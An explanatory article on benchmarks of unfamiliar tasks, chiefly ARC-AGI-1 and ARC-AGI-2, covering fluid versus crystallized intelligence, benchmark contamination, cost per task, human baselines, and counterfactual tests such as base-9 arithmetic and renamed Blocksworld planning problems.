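# Benchmarks of unfamiliar tasks as measures of fluid reasoning and early signs of AI progress

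## What is fluid reasoning, and why test it with unfamiliar tasks?

A novel-task benchmark tests AI systems on tasks that its designers try to make unlike anything in the systems' training data. It is meant to show whether a system can solve a problem when it has nothing similar to recall. The best-known series, ARC-AGI, began with François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which proposed a definition of intelligence and an accompanying set of small grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. New versions followed in 2025 and 2026. The ARC Prize foundation now maintains the series, verifies scores and runs yearly competitions.

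The makers of ARC-AGI claim that it measures fluid reasoning, the ability to solve a new problem with little help from learned knowledge. They also say it detected the arrival of reasoning models, a new kind of AI system, which would make it an early sign of progress. Either claim could be true without the other. Both go back to an idea that psychologists developed for human test takers around 1940.

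### Fluid and crystallized ability

In the late 1930s, the psychologist Donald Hebb tested patients in Montreal after surgeons had removed part of their brains to stop epileptic seizures. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) describes the results that puzzled him. Four patients had lost the left frontal lobe, but their scores on the standard intelligence test of the day showed no sign of a drop, though only one had taken the test before the operation. Another patient scored well above average on language tests and below average on tests with blocks and mazes. Hebb remarked that the language scores alone might have convinced an examiner that nothing was wrong. He came to think that test scores reflect both the ability to find new solutions and the lasting habits formed by using it, which can survive when the ability itself is damaged.

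Raymond Cattell, who had been trying to build a "culture-free" intelligence test, took up the idea. Brown argues from Cattell and Hebb's letters that Cattell largely renamed Hebb's two kinds of intelligence, but Cattell's names are the ones still used. In a 1943 paper, Cattell described fluid ability as a general capacity to perceive relations between things, new or old. He described crystallized ability as habits of judgement in a particular field that were built up through fluid ability but no longer require fresh insight. A pupil who balances a chemical equation before anyone has taught her the method is using fluid ability, while a chemist who has balanced hundreds of them is using crystallized knowledge, the facts and skills he has already learned.

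According to *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, a study of adolescents, the definitions have hardly changed since then. Fluid intelligence grows until young adulthood, levels off and then declines, while crystallized intelligence can keep growing well into adult life. Most current intelligence tests report a score for each.

The classic test of fluid reasoning is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John Raven and Lionel Penrose devised in 1936. It has 60 items in order of difficulty. Each item shows a pattern with a piece missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from six to eight options. For example, the top row of a grid might hold one circle, then two, then three; the middle row one square, then two, then three; and the bottom row one triangle, then two, then a gap. The answer is three triangles. To find it, the test-taker needs to see that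 the number of shapes increases across each row and that the shape changes from one row to the next, which takes no vocabulary or school facts.

Suppose one test taker has worked through several books of these puzzles and has learned to check count, shape, shading and rotation in turn. She and a beginner may both get 50 out of 60, but her score is partly the result of habit, and Cattell used "crystallized" to describe habit in a particular field. In 1941 he and his colleagues wrote a test score as a sum of separate terms, which Brown reproduces. The terms represent inborn ability, its later development, closeness to the culture of the test, fatigue, motivation, special abilities, chance, and familiarity with tests, or "test sophistication". An examiner sees only the total, and can't tell from it whether five extra points came from practice or ability.

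In 1998, the publishers of Raven's test released parallel sets of items because so many people knew the originals. Chollet notes that intelligence testing relies on the assumption that people do not practise for the tests. This assumption is roughly safe for humans, since few practise and a person can only do so many puzzles in a month. But the developer of an AI system can generate a million matrix puzzles and train the system on all of them.

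### Why ordinary benchmarks mix the two

A large language model begins as a base model, a network that has learned to predict text but has not been further trained to reason at length. Its training text covers much of the public web, including textbooks, exam papers, programming forums and worked answers. When a base model gets a law exam question right, it may have derived the answer from the facts of the case. It may also have learned the doctrine from textbooks or seen the question itself on a revision site. A law exam partly tests knowledge of doctrine, so learning it from textbooks is legitimate, but the score does not separate that knowledge from reasoning.

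Test items can slip into a language model's training corpus by accident. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, calls this contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use the word more broadly and argue that keeping a test secret closes only one of five routes to contamination.

Keeping test items secret stops a model from training on them, but contamination can still occur in other ways. Secret items may be based on published material, as when genetics questions are drawn from case reports that are already on the web. The training data may run past the date when the answer to a forecasting question became known, so the question tests memory instead. An agent with tools can also find answers during the test, in a leftover file or on the open web. Even if no item or fact has leaked, the items may follow a pattern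 so common in training data that a model can answer by following the pattern, without reasoning, much like a person who has practised Raven's matrices. Angulo and colleagues point to earlier work on mathematical word problems, in which models that did well on freshly written problems often failed after someone changed the names and numbers or added an irrelevant clause. In such cases, they argue, contamination has changed what the score measures.

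For most models, nobody outside the company can check how common this is, because the training data are secret. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model with open training data. They searched a 1% sample of its pretraining text and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes, for "semantic duplicates", which are training examples that look different from a test item but pose the same task or supply the insight that solves it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The filters that AI companies use to clean their data match strings of characters, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

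The same researchers then measured how such duplicates affect scores. They trained models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories, and tested them on the other half. Mixing in duplicates at a rate of 4 per 10,000 training items, which they estimate is the natural rate, raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 percentage points in Olmo 3 and two other models. Training on text that was only similar in topic hardly helped. The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, so the paper calls them shallow generalization.

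Two things weaken the result somewhat. First, Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark for MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, and a test that hard may fail to detect a real improvement. Second, the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR items, so for that benchmark the experiment shows what contamination would do if it were present. Still, a model can gain ten points on items it has never seen by becoming familiar with the type, so a fluid test needs a new kind of task as well as new items that are kept private.

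*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes two ways that designers have tried to make tests harder for strong models. Some ask for increasingly obscure expert knowledge, which also makes the tests depend more on crystallized knowledge. Others, including ARC-AGI, remove the need for such knowledge and test only whether models can infer abstract rules. Patel and colleagues, who work at Meta and have built a rival benchmark, think that the expert tests conflate memorization with capability and that the abstract ones separate reasoning from the settings in which it matters.

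### Skill, and how efficiently a system acquires it

Chollet's paper argues for taking knowledge out of the tests. AI researchers had long measured progress by skill at particular tasks, such as chess. Chollet objects that developers who know the task in advance can reach almost any level of performance, given unlimited training data or unlimited freedom to build knowledge of the task into the program. Their result is little evidence of how the system would handle a different task. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If one person takes an hour to reach a certain standard at a card game and another takes a year, most of us would call the first person quicker.

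Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalization by how much novelty a system can handle. A program that plays tic-tac-toe from a complete table of moves meets no novelty, so it does not generalize. An image classifier trained on thousands of photographs of cats and dogs shows local generalization when it correctly labels a new photograph, because the item is new but the task is familiar. A system with broad generalization could handle a wide family of related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization extends to wholly new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before, and when Chollet wrote, only living things had shown it. He also insists that the task be new to both the system and its developer, because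 a developer who knows the task may have done the generalizing and built in the result.

From this he derives a measure. For a single task it has roughly this form:

> efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalization) ÷ (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence, over some range of tasks, is then a weighted average of this quantity.

Suppose a car has learned to drive on dry roads and must now drive on ice. *Skill* is how well it ends up driving, for example whether it stays in its lane. *Difficulty of generalization* is the gap between the simplest way of driving that works perfectly on dry roads and a way that works on ice. If the test road were also dry, the gap would be zero and success would earn no credit. *Priors* are the useful knowledge the car had before it started, such as an engineer's built-in formula for braking distance on ice. *Experience* is the new and relevant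 information it picks up in training, so its first skid counts for far more than its thousandth lap of a familiar dry street, which adds almost nothing.

Suppose two cars both reach full skill, 1, and the difficulty is 0.5 for each. The first began with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.3, so its efficiency is 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1.25. The second began with priors of 0.6 and needed experience of 0.4, so its efficiency is 0.5 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.5. Both would score the same on a driving test, but the first is two and a half times as efficient on Chollet's measure.

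Nobody has computed this measure for a real system. In the full version, the difficulty in the numerator and every quantity in the denominator are calculated from the lengths of computer programs. Priors, for example, are the share of the shortest program for the task that the system already contains at the start. But a mathematical theorem shows that no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, however fast the computer. In practice, one could get only rough upper bounds on its length. For a language model, one would also have to know how much of the solution was in its weights before the test began. Chollet concedes that a full account of a system's priors is generally impractical, and that his own benchmark does not quantify the difficulty of generalization.

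He tries to keep the denominator of the fraction small by design. The puzzles of the original ARC-AGI limit experience by showing only a few worked examples of a hidden rule. To limit priors, they draw only on Core Knowledge, a term from the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It covers notions that people have from birth or acquire very early with little teaching: objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and counting, and simple geometry such as symmetry or inside and outside. The puzzles use no language. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's statement of its principles, explains that a task in written English would disadvantage both people who speak no English and AI systems that had not trained on large amounts of text.

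So the score on those puzzles, the share solved, measures skill under conditions that ought to make skill a fair stand-in for efficiency. Those conditions hold reasonably well for people. It is less clear that they hold for language models, because limiting the knowledge the puzzles require doesn't limit the knowledge a solver brings to them. Whether this makes the scores misleading is disputed.

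*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, also questions the definition. It accepts that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole notion reduces to it. ARC Prize, by contrast, defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. It rejects the more common definition, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, because that definition measures skill. This disagreement matters little for the use of ARC-AGI as an early sign of AI progress, since a test of one important component of intelligence could still give warning.

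### Thinking time, software and validity

Cattell's sum had a term for fatigue. AI systems don't tire, but their scores depend on conditions that have no close human counterpart. One is test-time compute, the computation a system uses while answering a problem. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. Many reasoning models let the user turn test-time compute up or down, which can change scores a lot. On the GIM benchmark, Patel and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with its reasoning step switched off and again at a medium setting. Its ability estimate rose from −0.85 to +0.17 on a logarithmic scale. A gain of that size would raise the expected score on a typical problem from 50% to above 70%, if the problem has a slope of one in their statistical model.

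A score also depends on the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, stores its memory and passes on its actions. A model that loses track of a long task in one harness may finish it in another that keeps better notes. Angulo and colleagues therefore treat a score as a joint property of the model, the harness, the effort allowed, the sample of tasks and the state of contamination, and they criticize leaderboards for publishing only the model and the score. In their audit of 41 model reports and evaluation papers, only 13% disclosed the effort allowed. The exact percentage is not very reliable, because their coders often disagreed about how to apply the categories.

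Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A bathroom scale can measure weight accurately, but it has no construct validity as a test of height, even though heavier people tend to be taller. Chollet emphasizes prediction. In his view, success on a valid test of a broad ability predicts success on other tasks within that ability's scope. Patel and colleagues object that nobody has shown that success on ARC-AGI predicts practical usefulness.

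### What a leading indicator has to do

A test that predicts success at other tasks may not predict it early. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the thing it is used to predict. A barometer is a good leading indicator of storms, and it illustrates three things to check. The first is lead time, the interval between the fall in pressure and the storm. A barometer that falls only as the rain starts is accurate but useless as a warning. The second is misses, which are storms that arrive without a fall in pressure, and the third is false alarms, which are falls in pressure that no storm follows. Misses and false alarms trade off against each other, since someone who treats every small fall as a warning will miss few storms but raise many false alarms.

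A benchmark serves as an early sign of progress if its scores predict gains in AI ability elsewhere, such as in software engineering or scientific work. Contamination can cause false alarms by raising the score without any gain elsewhere. A benchmark can also miss real progress if all systems score near zero or all score near the maximum, because their abilities can then improve without changing the score. Lead time should be measured from the day the score was published, because people outside a company can't use a result it keeps private.

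Measures of AI ability have mostly gone up over the years, so a rise in almost any score will be followed by a rise in something else. Testing whether a benchmark gives early signs of progress therefore requires a more distinct event, such as a sudden change of pace, with a target and a time window fixed in advance. It also requires enough of these events, because three successes would be encouraging but wouldn't show much about how often the benchmark fails as an early sign.

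## How do the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 work?

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 includes a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstration pairs. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid, the input, into the second, the output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid, the test input, to produce the missing output. Every task has at least two demonstration pairs and usually has three, and some tasks have more than one test input. Grids are rectangles of any size from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

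People see the grid as colours on a screen, while a language model receives it as rows of digits, one digit for each colour. The choice of colour for each digit is arbitrary, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. The solver must decide the height and width of the answer and fill in every cell. A random guess on Raven's matrices has at least a one in eight chance of being right, but there are a billion ways to fill even a 3 by 3 grid with ten colours.

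An answer counts only if its size and every cell are correct. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test input, to accommodate slips and slightly ambiguous tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), a report on that year's competition, gives the limit as two, which still applies.

People wrote the tasks by hand. Chollet avoided generating them with a program because a developer who worked out how it operated could solve every task at once. The rules vary widely. One of the original tasks requires completing a symmetrical pattern, another requires extending a diagonal line that bounces off red obstacles, and a third requires picking out the object that appears most often.

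### A small puzzle, step by step

Here is an invented puzzle on a 3 by 3 grid, which is much smaller than most real ones. In the grid, 0 is an empty cell, 1 is blue, 2 is red, 3 is green and 4 is yellow.

```
                   Input       Output

Demonstration 1    2 0 0       0 0 0
                   0 0 3       0 0 0
                   0 0 0       2 0 3

Demonstration 2    0 4 0       0 0 0
                   0 0 0       0 0 0
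                   1 0 0       1 4 0

Test               2 0 1       ?
                   3 0 0
                   0 0 0
```

In both demonstrations, every coloured cell ends up at the bottom of the column it started in. At least two rules fit. Under a "bottom-row" rule, all coloured cells go to the bottom row, and if two of them start in the same column, the lower one replaces the upper one. Under a "stacking" rule, cells fall until they hit the floor or another cell. No column in the demonstrations has more than one coloured cell, so both rules give the same outputs there. They disagree about the test input, where red sits above green in the first column:

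```
Bottom-row rule    Stacking rule

0 0 0              0 0 0
0 0 0              2 0 0
3 0 1              3 0 1
```

The two answers differ in only one of their nine cells, but a solver who submits the wrong one gets no credit.

A third demonstration, with two coloured cells in one column, settles the matter:

```
                   Input       Output

Demonstration 3    4 0 0       0 0 0
                   1 0 0       4 0 0
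                   0 0 2       1 0 2
```

Yellow lands on top of blue, so cells stack. Under the bottom-row rule, yellow would have disappeared. The third demonstration alone would also fit a rule that moves every cell down one row if there is room, but that rule fails on the first demonstration, where red drops two rows.

Stranger rules could still fit all three demonstrations, such as one that stacks cells except in grids that contain purple. The solver has to prefer natural rules to strange ones, and Core Knowledge helps with this. A solver who expects objects to persist will doubt the bottom-row rule from the start, because it makes cells vanish, and might well choose stacking after only two demonstrations.

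The second attempt also helps with this kind of doubt, because a solver who had seen only the first two demonstrations could submit both answers. In the post that launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) explains that some tasks are deliberately ambiguous and need two guesses, and that the extra attempt also makes up for accidental ambiguity and mistakes in the data.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

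The puzzle above is worthless as a test for anyone who has already seen the answer, so ARC Prize keeps some tasks secret. The tasks of each version fall into four sets:

| Set | Tasks in ARC-AGI-1 | Tasks in ARC-AGI-2 | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize and, during a test, the company that runs the model |
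| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties |

Developers can train their systems on the public training tasks, which introduce the puzzles' format and concepts, and check their progress on the public evaluation tasks. A system could solve tasks in either set by remembering the answers, because the solutions are on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* notes that many leading language models have trained on data from GitHub.

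The private set gives the strongest protection. ARC Prize uses it in the yearly competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, where entries run without internet access. Developers who have never seen the tasks can't write the solutions into their programs, and the programs can't send the tasks to anyone. But a commercial model such as GPT-4o runs on its owner's computers, so testing it requires sending the tasks there.

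ARC Prize added the semi-private set for such models in 2024. The set guards against earlier exposure to the tasks on the public web, but it relies on companies to honor ARC Prize's testing policy, which requires them to agree to keep no data from the test. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks may leak anyway, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year to replace exposed tasks with new ones.

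ARC Prize also compares scores on public and secret tasks. In 2024 it reran icecuber, the program that won the first competition in 2020. Icecuber solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones. ARC Prize listed several possible causes, including overfitting (tuning to the quirks of the public tasks), a difference in difficulty, and chance, because the sets are small. Today ARC Prize accepts an outside developer's score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, or 3 points on ARC-AGI-2.

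Scores can leak information about secret tasks even if nobody sees the tasks. The organizers of all four ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks and told entrants their scores during each competition, about 10,000 scores in total according to Chollet and colleagues. An entrant who adds a routine for mirror images and sees the score rise by one point has learned that a hidden task probably involves mirror images. With ARC-AGI-2, entrants see only their scores on the semi-private tasks during the competition, and the organizers use the private tasks for the final result.

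A model can become familiar with the type of task even when the test tasks are secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) concedes that a model with enough training on public ARC data can overfit to the hidden tasks if the two are too similar. Comparing public and semi-private scores would not reveal this overfitting, because familiarity with the format raises both scores.

### Why scores come with a cost per task

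Since March 2025, ARC Prize has published the cost per task beside every score. Some systems search through many programs or lines of reasoning for an answer, and they usually solve more tasks when they search for longer. Chollet and colleagues therefore argue that a score reflects both the method and its computing budget. They estimated that one existing method, in which a language model writes and repairs candidate programs, could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it tried about 100 million programs per task, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks.

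Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 with a bigger budget. ARC Prize tested the model by itself and in a harness from the developer Poetiq, which has the model refine its answers repeatedly. According to Chollet and colleagues, the harness raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. Someone who saw only the two scores might think that Google had released a much better model.

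ARC Prize chose dollars because it considers cost the most direct way to compare people with machines. It reports $17 per task for the people who tested ARC-AGI-2, but most of that was an attendance fee, and ARC Prize thinks the true limit for people is closer to $2 to $5. For models, it uses the retail price of computation. It also caps spending on any test on the semi-private set at $10,000, or about $83 per task for ARC-AGI-2.

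Cost per task is an imperfect stand-in for the efficiency Chollet wanted to measure. A company that halves its prices makes its model look twice as efficient without changing it. More importantly, the figure leaves out the cost of training. A developer could spend a great deal on ARC-like training data to build a system that solves each task for a few cents. The published cost does show when a high score came from heavy spending during the test.

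### What changed in ARC-AGI-2

Chollet and his collaborators began work on a second version in late 2021 and released it in March 2025. They kept the format but wanted to fix several faults in the tasks. The worst was that brute-force search could solve too many of them. A brute-force program has a library of simple operations, such as rotating, mirroring and recolouring, and tries combinations of them until one reproduces all the demonstrations. If the library contains an operation that drops cells to the floor, the program will solve the puzzle above almost at once, without any insight.

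The best single entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks, and all the entries together solved 49%. Every successful team used some form of brute-force search. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers removed from the evaluation sets every task that an entry had solved in 2020.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical paper on the new version, describes how the designers made the tasks harder. They used larger grids with more objects and tried to make each task unique, treating two tasks as redundant if they thought one program could solve both. They also combined familiar ideas in new ways, mainly in the following four ways.

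Some tasks have several rules that interact. In one example, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured objects, and fits each one into the hole of the same shape. Other tasks have many steps, each depending on the one before. For example, the position of each object may determine where the next one goes, so it is almost impossible to see where the last object belongs without placing all the others first.

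In other tasks, the rule depends on context. In the paper's example, shapes move to the left or right side of the grid and stack there, depending on the colour of their outlines. A version of the falling-cells puzzle could have cells fall if the top-left corner is blue and rise if it is red. Someone who noticed only that cells pile up at an edge would get some grids wrong.

Other tasks define their own symbols. In one grid, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key, and a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. When ARC Prize studied how reasoning models failed, it found that they checked for symmetry and identified connected parts but did not assign meaning to the symbols.

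The changes hurt brute-force search. Icecuber's score dropped from 17% on ARC-AGI-1 to 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. But every other system in the paper's comparison, including o3, also scored 3% or less on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper treats scores below 5% as noise. The designers chose the new tasks partly because existing systems failed at similar ones, so low scores at launch were to be expected. The drop therefore does not mean that any system became less able, and scores on the two versions do not form a single series.

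To learn how hard the tasks were for people, the designers tested 407 members of the public in a conference room in San Diego, in 90-minute sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. Each person received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for every task solved. Of their 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, 62% succeeded, and an attempt typically took a little over two minutes.

The designers used these results to filter the tasks, keeping one as a candidate only if at least two people had solved it, or at least one of its test inputs, within two attempts. They then divided the evaluation tasks so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private sets differed by about one percentage point. A difference in difficulty therefore no longer explains why a system does much better on the public tasks, though it could have explained icecuber's results on ARC-AGI-1.

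Participants differed widely in occupation and in experience with programming, mathematics and puzzles. None of these factors had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance. The paper takes this as evidence that the tasks require general problem-solving rather than specialized knowledge, which is the benchmark's aim. However, the factors were self-reported, and imprecise survey answers could hide a modest effect.

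### What "solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. The figure means that every task passed the two-person rule, which was guaranteed because the designers removed the tasks that failed it. It doesn't mean that any individual has solved all the tasks. In the table that accompanied the launch, ARC Prize gave 100% for the human panel and 60% for the average person.

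The two figures are consistent. If ten people try every task and each has a 60% chance of solving any given one, the chance that at least two of them solve it is 99.8%. Nearly every task would therefore pass the rule, even though each person fails four tasks in ten on average.

The rule can also let through tasks that few people can solve. The LessWrong post *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated* points out that if only one person in nine could solve a task, a group of nine testers would still include at least two solvers about 26% of the time. On the post's interpretation of the paper, more than 300 candidate tasks failed the rule, so the designers probably produced a fair number of very hard tasks, and some of them may have passed by luck.

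Estimates of average human performance depend on which tasks are included and how success is measured. According to *ARC-AGI-2*, an average of 75% of the people who attempted a test input solved it, and the average person solved 66% of the tasks they tried. The LessWrong post argues that the easier public training tasks raise the 75% figure. For the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, the post uses one of the paper's charts to get an average of about 4.8 solvers per task. Since nine or ten people attempted each task, the average success rate would be 53% or less.

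People might have done better under other conditions. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so the best way to make money, according to the post, was to skip hard tasks for easier ones. Ambiguity may also have lowered scores. If a task has several equally good answers and the designers accept only one, even an ideal solver will sometimes give a different one.

The best evidence of how well people do on ARC-AGI-1 comes from outside ARC Prize. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most participants got five random tasks from either the 400 public training tasks or the 400 public evaluation tasks. On average, ten to twelve people tried each task. They had three attempts at each task, with no time limit, and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

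| Attempts allowed | Average on training tasks | Average on evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person. Individual scores varied widely around the averages. In the evaluation group, a third of people solved every task they tried and a sixth solved none.

About a quarter of that group dropped out before finishing, which makes the average uncertain. LeGris and colleagues found that the three-attempt average on the evaluation tasks fell to 55.9% if they counted all the missing tasks as failures and rose to 68.9% if they counted them as successes. They also warn that the result describes how paid online workers typically perform at a given rate of pay, and that better rewards for correct answers might have changed it.

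A second attempt helped people more than it helped the AI systems of the time. It raised the human average on the evaluation tasks from 47.8% to 60.2%, an increase of about a quarter. The stronger of two systems built on language models improved from 38.5% to 42%, an increase of only 9%. People seem to have learned more than these systems did from being told that they were wrong.

This affects a comparison that ARC Prize made when it launched ARC-AGI-2. Its table gave the human average as 64.2% on the first version and 60% on the second, and stated that all scores allowed two attempts. But 64.2% is the three-attempt figure from LeGris and colleagues. Their two-attempt average is 60.2%, almost the same as on ARC-AGI-2. This seems to support ARC Prize's claim that the second version is just as easy for people, but the groups were too different to settle it. LeGris and colleagues tested online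 workers on nearly flat pay, while ARC Prize tested people in a conference room who earned $5 per solution. The technical paper itself describes the new tasks as more demanding, since people could solve many of the old ones almost instantly.

For ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's table also lists a human panel score of 98%. ARC Prize notes under the table that this figure comes from the public evaluation tasks, although the LessWrong post takes it for the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks, because two early testers scored 97% and 98% on those. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, 97.8% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one person within two attempts, so the 98% may well be that result, rounded. If so, neither panel figure is an individual's score. A system that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 has beaten the average tester but failed 36 of 120 tasks that at least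 two people could solve.

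## How else can a task be made unfamiliar, and what did such tests find?

ARC-AGI's designers write puzzles by hand, which is slow, and a low score doesn't show whether the model could have done a familiar version of the task. Other researchers have changed one condition of a task that models already do well, written programs that generate the same puzzle at larger and larger sizes, or invented new rules or games.

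### Altering a familiar task

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) explain how altering a task can test whether a model has learned a general procedure. Most tasks combine such a procedure with some usual conditions. When we add numbers, for example, the procedure is to add column by column and carry when a column overflows, and the usual condition is base 10. A model that has learned the procedure should add about as well in another base. If it has learned answers or habits that work only in base 10, its accuracy should drop.

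In base 10, 45 + 36 is 81. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, the answer is 82. Five plus six is eleven, which is one nine with two left over, so the solver writes 2 and carries 1. Four plus three plus the carried 1 is 8. A model that answers 81 has probably fallen back on base-10 arithmetic.

A wrong answer could also mean that the model doesn't know what base 9 is. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier comprehension check to each task. For arithmetic, they asked which number follows a given one (in base 9, 8 is followed by 10). If a model passes the check but still gets the sums wrong, it is less likely that it misunderstood the instruction.

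Wu and colleagues built eleven tasks, each with an ordinary and an altered version. For programming, they made up a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. For chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether an opening was legal. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

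This inference holds only if the altered task is no harder in itself, which is difficult to guarantee. Someone who adds fluently in base 10 will be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, but that doesn't mean she can't reason. So a moderate drop in performance is compatible with real understanding.

Those models are now old, but some newer ones still show the drop. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports on two small models trained with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method that also produces reasoning models. When the problems stated rules that contradicted what the models had learned, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one.

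Analogies between strings of letters led to a longer argument. If *a b c* changes to *a b d*, what should *i j k* change to? Most people would say *i j l*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models can solve a wide range of such problems. Critics pointed out that the ordinary alphabet appears throughout the training data, and they tried other alphabets. If the alphabet begins *m t b k r w*, for example, then *m t b* changes to *m t k*, and *b k r* changes to *b k w*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) defend their finding in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*.

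One of the critiques, *Response* (2023), gave GPT-3 and human volunteers problems with an invented alphabet and with steps of two letters instead of one. Webb and colleagues replied that language models could solve the new variants too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell then compared people with GPT models on alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and on alphabets made of symbols. The models generally passed comprehension checks in which they had to give the next letter in the new alphabet. The argument was about models from before 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

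Planning problems show the trend better, because researchers have made the same comparison with several generations of models. The usual example is Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The solver has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. If blocks *a* and *b* are on the table and the goal is to have *a* on *b*, the plan is to pick up *a* and stack it on *b*.

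Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same puzzle but replaces the words. "Pick up" might become "zorb" and "stack" might become "quill", so the plan would be to zorb *a* and quill it on *b*. The prompt still defines exactly when each action is possible and what it changes. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it never uses the meaning of the words.

Early language models struggled even with the ordinary names. GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld cases in *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports how OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, did on ordinary and renamed Blocksworld. Earlier models had always done poorly on the renamed version, but the paper calls the o1 models "surprisingly effective". Their performance still dropped quickly as plans became longer.

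Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the comparison on much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (a box-pushing game) and a transport problem. They also made a second version of each task, replacing all the names with random strings. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model solved.

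| Model | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

The best conventional planner in the study solved 234 tasks, so Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched it without any help from the names. The gap has almost closed for this model, but it wrote substantially more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The two scores alone don't show this extra effort, just as ARC scores wouldn't show effort without a cost per task.

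Random names may also fail to disguise a task. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly recognized four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure. It could then use what it had learned about them. But it never identified the other four domains, and it still solved 134 of their tasks with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary ones, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

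The gap is still wide for some weaker models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave the same 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, and replaced more and more of the names with meaningless tokens. The model solved 27 problems with the original names and 16 with all of them replaced. It always attempted a plan, so the extra failures were invalid plans, not refusals. With only 40 problems, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

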